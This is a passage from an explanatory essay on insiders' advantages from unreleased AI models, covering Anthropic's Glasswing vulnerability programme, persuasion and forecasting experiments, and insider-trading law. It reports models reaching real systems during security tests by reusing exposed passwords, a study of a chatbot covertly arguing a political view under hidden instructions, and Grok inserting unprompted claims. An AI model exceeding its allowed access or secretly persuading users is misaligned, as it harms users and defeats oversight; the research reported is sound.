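The partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the launch price of Fable 5. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

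In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot check how well it applied its criteria.

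Those criteria favour suppliers whose software many others rely on. A regional hospital might benefit when one of its suppliers fixes a flaw, but it could not use the model to check its own custom software. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, or at most one for every thousand on that estimate.

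### The dispute over the head start

The case for Glasswing is that attackers would soon have similar models, so the people maintaining the most important software needed a head start. Mozilla's experience supports this. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Every Firefox user who installs the update benefits, including people to whom Anthropic would never have given access to the model.

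In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie agree that it was sensible to let the largest software makers patch first. But they object that a private company alone decided which infrastructure to defend first, when its mistakes would harm people who had no say in the decision. They also warn that attackers with specialist knowledge could use Mythos to find flaws in industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banks' software, even though the model may find few there unaided. They want independent audits, mandatory publication of performance figures and funded access for academic researchers.

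In April, critics also complained that Anthropic had not published a false-alarm rate. It has since partly addressed this. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings, and had confirmed 94.2% of those.

People also disagree about how much better Mythos was than other models. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, and by June, Schneier was calling it "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). But a flaw is much easier to find once someone has described it, and Mythos had a clear lead in AISI's tests of attacks on whole networks. It is harder to tell how large its lead was in finding flaws, which is what the partners mainly needed it to do.

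Some defenders also complain about the restrictions. In *The safety penalty*, published by the security group of Cisco, a Glasswing partner, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to an attack, while attackers face no such limits. But the critics' best point is that defenders could have had their head start without Anthropic alone deciding who got it.

### How a stock of flaws loses value

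Even a company that wants every flaw fixed can end up with a large secret stock, because models find flaws faster than people can check and report them. A public dashboard maintained by Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for open-source software on 2 November, covering a year of work by Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

- 37,966 possible flaws found
- 6,376 reviewed by outside security firms, of which they confirmed 6,009
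- 5,087 reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without that outside review
- 629 patched, as far as Anthropic knows

So only about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch. The firms confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 1,862, leaving at most 4,147 confirmed but unreported. The true number is lower because the confirmed total includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). But Anthropic acknowledges that it still has many confirmed flaws to report, and attributes the backlog to limited capacity.

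A reported flaw can still be exploited until it is patched and users install the patch. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, presumably counting only those that had been patched. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies can patch their own code faster, and Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

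A flaw that its finder keeps secret can last much longer, but only until someone else searches the code with a good enough tool. One flaw in OpenBSD lasted 27 years. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and any of those models can search the same code.

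A planned attack can become useless long before a secret stock of flaws runs out. Suppose other people find and fix a hypothetical 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, about 53% (0.9⁶) still work. If an attack needs three particular flaws, and each survives independently of the others, the chance that all three still work is only about 15% (0.53³).

The developer can also find new flaws to replace those it loses, as long as its model is better than everyone else's, so the lead in capability is worth more than any list of flaws. It can run its own model at cost, while most defenders pay the list price. This advantage matters if, as Drew Breunig argues, defenders must spend more on finding exploits in a system than attackers will spend on exploiting them (reported in Willison 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*).

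### From holding flaws to using them

Every use of a zero-day risks exposing it. If defenders notice the intrusion and work out how it happened, they can report the flaw, and it soon stops working against other targets. Quiet spying is therefore less likely to expose a zero-day than sabotage, which victims are bound to notice. A company that planned to use its zero-days more than once would have to choose its targets carefully.

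The legal risk is also greater for a company than for most hackers. Kevin Mandia, a veteran security executive, thinks fear of American retaliation will probably keep hackers from seriously attacking critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Those hackers may live in countries that will not extradite them, but Anthropic and OpenAI have offices, bank accounts and executives in the United States, where breaking into computers is a crime and their employees could report it.

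Anthropic also publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Once it reveals the details of a flaw, anyone can check them against the hash. If an attacker had used the flaw after the hash was published, investigators would then know that Anthropic had already been aware of it. This would do little to stop a dishonest insider, who could leave a useful flaw off the list.

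There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has deliberately used such a stock for its own ends. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Those incidents show poor control of the models, not a plan to gain power. Martin also reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, since outsiders would not know about a successful secret break-in.

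The power to choose whom to warn carries almost none of these risks, and Anthropic has used it openly. Glasswing gave some of the world's largest companies a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and brought it publicity that Schneier called "a fantastic PR move". It also let Anthropic influence whose software became safer first. This influence is real, but it falls far short of the power to coerce a government, and it shrinks as other models catch up. The US government also showed that it can overrule the company when it imposed export controls on newer Mythos-class models in June.

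### How governments decide

Governments have faced the same choice between disclosing flaws and keeping them secret for years, because their intelligence agencies want to use some flaws that other departments want fixed. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. Agencies with competing interests weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the harm it could do and the chance that someone else will find it. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described a similar process in 2018, in which disclosure is the default. Keeping flaws secret is still dangerous under such procedures, as the US National Security Agency found when it lost control of its EternalBlue exploit.

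Anthropic's policy favours disclosure more than the government procedures do. It normally publishes a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, although many flaws go unreported for longer because of the backlog. But the government procedures include some participants who want the flaw fixed and others who want to keep it, whereas Anthropic sets its own priorities. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large projects of this kind, but in October it moved Glasswing's members into an expanded access programme that it runs itself.

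## Could private access to better advice and persuasion win influence?

Persuasion and planning are legal, so an insider who used an unreleased model for them would run much less risk than one who used it for hacking. Forethought expects exclusive access to help coup plotters with both propaganda and political strategy. Persuasion needs an audience, and someone in the audience may notice. Strategic advice is harder to detect because rivals see only the resulting decisions, and can't tell whether they came from a model, a clever colleague or luck.

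There is far more evidence on persuasion than on strategic advice. In tests on tens of thousands of people, researchers found AI very persuasive in open conversation but much less so when it hid its purpose. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI gives better strategic advice than the best human advisers.

### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

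The AI beat every group of human persuaders. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
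|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had spent eight hours practising against it. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

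In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation decision. Someone trying to swing a vote this way would therefore do best to reach people shortly beforehand or keep talking to them.

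The experiments also made persuasion easier than it usually is. The listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. The human persuaders were strangers to them, so the results don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a trusted doctor.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company might try to influence its users quietly through the chatbot they already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot service they built. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, let them get used to the service for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

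For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers measured opinion with three questions about basic income. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote for a payment of $1,500 a month, that would be a shift of about 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 from the open conversation. The 1-point figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

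The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw the argument. Even among users who saw it because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, which suggests that a passing remark in a conversation about something else is less persuasive than a full argument.

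Users with the altered chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it about as much during the experiment. A company could have its chatbot argue harder or more often, but that would be easier to catch. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and the New York Times reported on it that month.

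The experiment could overstate or understate what a company could do. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so covert persuasion in a real election would probably have less effect. But they gave the chatbot only a restrained instruction, while a determined company could train a model to persuade and keep using it for years. Even 1 point could decide a close election if the chatbot reached enough voters.

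### What an unreleased model would add

All the models in these experiments were already available to the public. An insider's advantage is therefore only the extra persuasion an unreleased model could provide, and the evidence suggests this is small.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. On average, using ten times as much computing power to train a model made it only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a second model choose among the draft replies of a small model with downloadable weights, picking the one that seemed most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions. An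 outsider with modest resources can apparently get much of the persuasive ability of a far larger model.

The differences between companies' models are also fairly modest. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In one test, a campaign video raised support for an immigration policy by 13.5 points, while the weakest chatbot raised it by 18.8 and the strongest by 22.4. Switching from the video to any chatbot added more support than switching from the weakest chatbot to the strongest. In the second experiment, which used newer models, the range was wider, from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the margins of error were also wider.

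Safeguards hardly limited the released models either. In both experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the models almost never refused to argue the assigned side. A helpful-only model gives an insider a real advantage in hacking, but it would add little to ordinary political argument. It might still help with fraud or impersonation.

These trends may not hold, since nobody has published persuasion results for a model as far ahead as Claude Mythos Preview was in April. But if the AI's advantage comes from making many claims quickly, there may be little left to gain, because released models already write faster than people can read.

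Control of a popular chatbot looks more valuable than a private model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that AI companies could gain influence even if every political campaign had the same models, because the companies decide which positions those models will argue for. That power depends on having a released product with many users. It is also limited because people don't often talk to chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of Claude conversations in the United States in late September 2026, and requests for voting recommendations in about 0.01%.

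An insider might not need a large audience. Winning over one minister or a few board members could matter more than moving a million voters by a point. No experiment has tested persuasion on such people, who usually know who is trying to persuade them and also hear from the other side. Results from paid volunteers are therefore a poor guide to how they would respond.

### Forecasts, bargains and business advice

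A good strategist has to predict what will happen, work out how each possible action would change it, and deal with people who have different goals. Researchers have tested parts of this skill separately.

The best evidence comes from forecasting. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. It uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

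Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute was comparing improving AI with a frozen human score. Good Judgment's business is human superforecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the problem. But a contest against live opponents gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer 2026 contest.

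Private access to a frontier model doesn't seem to have determined who leads in AI forecasting. The top system on ForecastBench in July came from a startup, Cassi AI, which combines several models with software that searches for recent information. Google DeepMind and xAI also had systems that matched the superforecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the startups' specialised systems. An AI company could build similar software around an unreleased model, but if any has done so, it hasn't published the results.

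Predicting events is also easier than advising on them. A strategist needs to know what will happen if the company cuts its prices or the minister resigns. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions like these about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI is probably still behind the top superforecasters on them. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. This summer, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem this year, and OpenAI's unreleased model solved one in September.

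Negotiation offers the most direct test of a hidden difference in the quality of AI help. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. In two of the market's four runs, Anthropic secretly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. People represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as Opus users rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

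The market was small and friendly, and the volunteers all worked for the company running it. The gap between Opus and Haiku is also probably much larger than the usual gap between an internal model and the best one on sale. Still, the result is relevant to insiders because it shows a person can lose money to a better model without feeling cheated.

The evidence on business strategy is less favorable to the models. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, gave several models seven common business dilemmas. The models mostly recommended the fashionable option, such as long-term over short-term plans, whatever the company's circumstances. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers compared the models to a new MBA graduate or a junior consultant. The finding shows that the advice was generic, not that companies did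 badly by following it. But generic advice gives a company little advantage, because competitors can get it too.

There seems to be no comparable experiment on political strategy, so claims that an unreleased model could out-plan a party, a ministry or a rival company are extrapolations from evidence about forecasting, bargaining and general ability.

### Why strategy is hard to learn

AI has improved fastest where a computer can quickly check the answer, as with a proof in Lean. Persuasion is harder to score, but a researcher can still ask people for their opinion before and after a ten-minute chat. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 such conversations to train the model that picked the most persuasive replies. Forecasts take longer to score, but many can be checked within weeks.

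A strategic decision may take years to succeed or fail, and luck and other people's choices affect the result. Nobody sees what would have happened under a different plan. A company that enters a new market and triples its profits may have had excellent advice, or poor advice during a boom. A model trained on a few hundred cases like this would have trouble learning which decisions were good.

Developers can train on substitutes for real-world results, but each has problems. If experts grade the advice, a model may learn to write what experts find convincing, whether or not it would work. Simulations let a developer replay the same decision many times. The Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. But a model that plays Freeciv very well may still misjudge how a real parliament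 will behave.

Strategic skill may come from general intelligence without much specific training, as much of it presumably does in humans. Even then, the person using the model would have trouble knowing how far to trust it. In the persuasion experiments, people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so an executive who relies on a very articulate private adviser could become more confident without making better decisions.

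### Ten contests

Suppose a very good adviser raises an insider's chance of winning from 50% to 60% in each of ten independent contests, such as lawsuits, contract bids or votes on regulation. The ten-point increase is an assumption, since nobody has measured such an effect.

Raising the probability of winning each of ten contests from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected number of wins only from five to six, but it more than doubles the chance of winning at least seven, from about 17% to 38%. With a probability *p* of winning each contest, that chance is the sum of C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 7 to 10. If winning one contest also brings money or allies for the next, the advantage could grow further.

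Outsiders would find this advantage hard to detect. A person with no adviser and even odds would win seven or more of ten contests about one time in six, so such a record wouldn't prove that someone had help. It would take about 150 contests to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The insider would have the same difficulty judging whether the adviser helps.

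The calculation also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated. If it has a consistent weakness, such as a tendency to recommend fashionable strategies, it may give bad advice in several contests at once. The average could still be six wins, but very good and very bad runs would both be more likely.

If every opponent has the same adviser and uses it equally well, the insider's chance of winning each contest returns to 50%, and the chance of at least seven wins returns to 17%. The result again depends on money, facts and allies. An opponent could also ask the shared model what it would recommend to the other side. In a related point, Davidson told AXRP that leaders get a strategic edge if they can deny their opponents similarly powerful AI.

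Project Deal gives a rough idea of how much an opponent's model matters. Sellers represented by Opus got $24.18 on average when Haiku represented the buyer, but $18.63 when Opus did. The goods in the two groups may have differed, so the models may not account for all of the $5.55 gap. Giving both sides better advice can also benefit both, if it helps them find deals they would otherwise have missed.

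In practice, most opponents would have an adviser, but a weaker one than the insider's. Suppose a released model gives them half the benefit that the insider gets from an unreleased one, so the insider wins each contest 55% of the time. The chance of at least seven wins is then about 27%. An insider might keep that advantage over the public or a small charity for as long as the best models stay private, but may have no advantage over another frontier developer with its own unreleased model.

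## What can insiders gain from knowing what is coming?

An insider who never uses an unreleased model can still profit from knowing about it. Someone who hears that next month's release is good at legal research could sell shares in a legal publisher, bet on the release date, or tell a minister what to expect. This knowledge is also harder to confine than the model itself, because people still have it when they leave work.

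### What insiders learn early

Insiders usually see test results first, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. Release dates matter to rivals and to anyone who wants to bet on when a model will come out. Training plans show how many chips a company will need, which matters to chipmakers' shareholders, and product plans show which companies will soon face a new competitor. Insiders also learn about failures that outsiders may never hear about, such as a disappointing training run or a safeguard that doesn't work.

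An essay by Buck on the Redwood Research blog estimates the value of this private information. It compares having a job at a frontier developer, with the information that comes with it, to having a crystal ball that shows everything its owner would otherwise know *n* months from now. Buck would value the two equally at about 2.5 months, and the company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer. The number is a guess, and it measures how useful the information is for making AI safer, not for making money. It would presumably be higher for someone who knows nobody in the industry, because Buck already hears a lot of gossip.

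Buck thinks the most important secrets concern how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong in that training. Technical tricks generally matter least for Buck's purposes. One exception is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them.

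AI companies keep some information within particular teams, but Buck estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Employees know much less about rival companies. For example, the V3 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised most people, apparently including the staff of American AI companies.

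Some readers replied to Buck that the estimate missed something. One wrote that people inside a company may work on an idea years before the company knows it will succeed, which would make the advantage larger. Another pointed out that employees who believe they already know how to give a model some ability may ignore outside research on it. Both points seem plausible, and the second could make an insider a worse forecaster than a curious outsider.

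### What a day's notice is worth

For an investor, a single day can be enough. These are some of the largest falls in share prices that followed AI news:

| Date | News | Fall that day | How long the news had been public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model | Nvidia, 17% | One week |
| 3 February 2026 | Anthropic's add-ons for office work, including legal work | Thomson Reuters, about 16%; LegalZoom, about 20% | Four days |
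| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic's post on modernising old COBOL programs | IBM, about 13% | Same day |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could build good models cheaply.

Suppose someone with $100,000 had known on Friday 24 January what would happen to Nvidia on Monday. They could have sold $100,000 of borrowed shares at Friday's closing price and bought them back 17% cheaper, for a profit of $17,000 before costs. Put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, would have paid much more. Assume that options to sell at Friday's price, expiring the following Friday, cost 3% of the share price:

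- Shares covered by the options: $100,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $3.33 million
- Value of the options after the fall: 17% of $3.33 million ≈ $567,000
- Profit: $567,000 − $100,000 ≈ $467,000

If the shares had not fallen, the trader would have lost the whole $100,000. Assuming those are the only two outcomes, the bet makes money on average when the chance of the fall is above 3 ÷ 17, or about 18%, so a trader doesn't need to be close to certain.

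But the valuable information here was how investors would react, and no AI company had it. R1 had been public for a week when Nvidia's shares fell. A DeepSeek employee who bet against Nvidia with one-week options just before the release would probably have lost the whole stake, because the shares ended the release week higher than they began it. The February falls in legal and data companies also came days after the launch, so anyone could have read about the products and sold, and insiders knew no better than anyone else which day investors would panic. Early knowledge of a product helps most when investors react at once, as they apparently did with IBM.

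### What US law forbids

US law doesn't forbid people from trading just because they have better information. An analyst who works out from public clues that a model is coming may trade on that conclusion.

Insider trading law applies to material nonpublic information, meaning facts not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important. When an event may not happen, courts weigh both its probability and its likely effect, following the Supreme Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). A firm launch date for a model that replaces legal databases would probably qualify, but a promising snapshot of a model halfway through training might not. A model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify, since it would bring in no direct revenue but investors could learn a good deal from it about the next product.

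The trader must also breach a duty. Employees who trade their own company's shares on such information breach a duty to its shareholders. A stranger who happens to overhear two engineers on a train normally owes no duty and can trade.

A person can also breach a duty by trading in another company's shares. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a partner at a law firm learned that one of the firm's clients planned to bid for the food company Pillsbury, and he bought Pillsbury shares and options. Although he owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, the Supreme Court held that he had committed fraud through misappropriation, meaning that he secretly used information that belonged to his firm and its client.

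Misappropriation matters a great deal in AI because, until November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares. Until then, the only public shares their staff could trade using inside knowledge were those of other companies, such as chipmakers, cloud providers and software firms that a new model might hurt.

The hardest case is now before an appeals court. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. Within minutes he bought options in Incyte, a similar company that had no part in the deal, and he made about $107,000 when Incyte's shares rose on the news. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him, and a jury found him liable in April 2024. *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024) reports that the judge fined him three times his profits and permanently barred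 him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

Much of the appeal concerns one sentence in Medivation's insider-trading policy. It barred staff from using inside information to trade in "another publicly traded company", then gave a list that included customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that the list was complete and that Incyte wasn't on it. At the hearing on 11 June 2026, one judge found the SEC's reading a "stretch", while another thought the policy's drafters had known what they were doing. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) concludes that even the more sympathetic judge's remarks point to a new trial at most. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

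If Panuwat wins because of how his employer's insider-trading policy was worded, an AI company's policy could determine whether its employees may short a software firm's stock. A policy at Anthropic that named only customers and competitors might cover the publisher of a legal database but not a call-centre operator whose work the next model can do. A broadly worded policy would remove most of the doubt.

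A larger gap in the law is that it does much more to stop employees from trading on a company's secrets than to protect outsiders when the company itself trades on them. Misappropriation means deceiving the source of the information, and a company that trades on its own plans deceives no source. If an AI developer bet against a publisher's shares the day before launching a competing product, it probably would not break insider-trading law, although other rules might apply. No frontier developer is publicly known to have done this.

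### Former insiders who invest

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the best-known former insider to found a fund. He left OpenAI in April 2024, published the essay *Situational Awareness* that June, and then started a hedge fund of the same name. The essay argued that AI would improve very quickly and need enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. Any reader who believed it could have bought shares in chipmakers and power companies.

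That is conviction, and trading on it is legal. Working at OpenAI probably made the conviction stronger, since watching models improve from inside the company is more persuasive than reading a chart. Secret facts, by contrast, go out of date. If Buck's estimate is roughly right, most of what a departing employee knows becomes public or irrelevant within months, so it can't explain several years of good returns. A former employee still has friends at the company, and a fund that traded on their tips could break the law. There seems to be no public evidence that Aschenbrenner's fund has done so. Its success isn't evidence of it, because many investors who had never worked in AI made money from the same shares.

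### Bets on release dates

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as the release of a model by the end of the month. The sums are much smaller than on the stock market, but the bet is far safer because an insider who knows the release date doesn't have to guess how investors will react to the release.

OpenAI has dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. The company's rules forbid staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including on these markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a February 2026 WIRED report. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades.

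WIRED also cited an analysis of bets on Polymarket, a large prediction market that records trades on a public blockchain. The financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

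The cluster before the browser launch is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI employees placed the bets, because the ledger shows each account's trades but not who owns it. One person may have opened all 13 accounts. An outsider who had seen a leak or an unfinished web page could also have placed the bets.

No AI employee appears to have faced criminal charges over a bet on a model release. The closest case concerns search data. On 27 May 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he used an internal tool to see Google's "Year in Search" results before publication. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025 he allegedly risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket bets and made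 about $1.2 million, a return of roughly 44%.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, filed a civil complaint on the same day. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company and advises companies to check that their trading policies cover prediction markets.

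The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, the type of financial contract that the CFTC oversees, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They also argue that a foreigner betting from Zurich on a foreign platform is outside US jurisdiction, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. An AI employee would have trouble making that last argument, since a competitor would want to know when GPT-7 is coming out. The other two could help anyone in a similar position, and the court does not appear to have ruled on them.

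Prediction markets have been ambivalent about insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and its rival Kalshi have courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets are a useful "signal". The argument has some merit, because if insiders push up the price of a contract on a June release, the public learns that a June release is likely, and the secret loses some of its value. But the insiders' profits come from the people who bet against them.

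By June, the markets were trying to curb the practice under pressure from Congress, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that open trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Polymarket data partly support him, because outsiders did find the suspicious accounts. However, an employer in one case and prosecutors in the other had to identify the people behind them.

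### When the employer goes public

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that valuation, a 1% move in the share price changes the company's value by about $17.5 billion.

Fraud law already covered private sales of Anthropic shares, but staff had few chances to sell. Now the shares have a price every trading day, and a delayed model or an excellent test result could move it. Until such news is public, an employee who knows it must not trade Anthropic shares or pass the news to a friend who will trade. Directors and senior officers must report their trades within two business days. The company may not give material news to selected investors before everyone else.

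These duties fit poorly with how Anthropic works. The Chinese-language report *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* (董) says that the company's chief executive gives staff a long talk on its direction twice a month and speaks freely in internal messages. This openness increases the number of employees who hold information they can't trade on.

In July, Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic was considering making all its employees sell their shares through preset plans, known as 10b5-1 plans after an SEC rule. An employee sets the dates, amounts or prices in advance, and the sales go ahead regardless of what they learn later. Usually only top executives and some finance and legal staff use these plans. Anthropic had not made a final decision at the time.

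Such plans would let the company keep talking openly to its staff, but an employee can't validly set one up while holding material secrets, and senior researchers at an AI company may rarely be without them. A plan for selling Anthropic shares also doesn't stop an employee from betting on Nvidia, a software firm or a release date.

For now, restrictions on sales after the listing limit how many shares most staff can sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes the terms Anthropic proposed on 10 November. Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, subject to a cap of 10% of the group's restricted holdings. More shares would become eligible 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus. If the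 final terms kept that schedule, the last date falls in early February 2027, when employees will have much more to gain from knowing about the next model.

### Telling officials first

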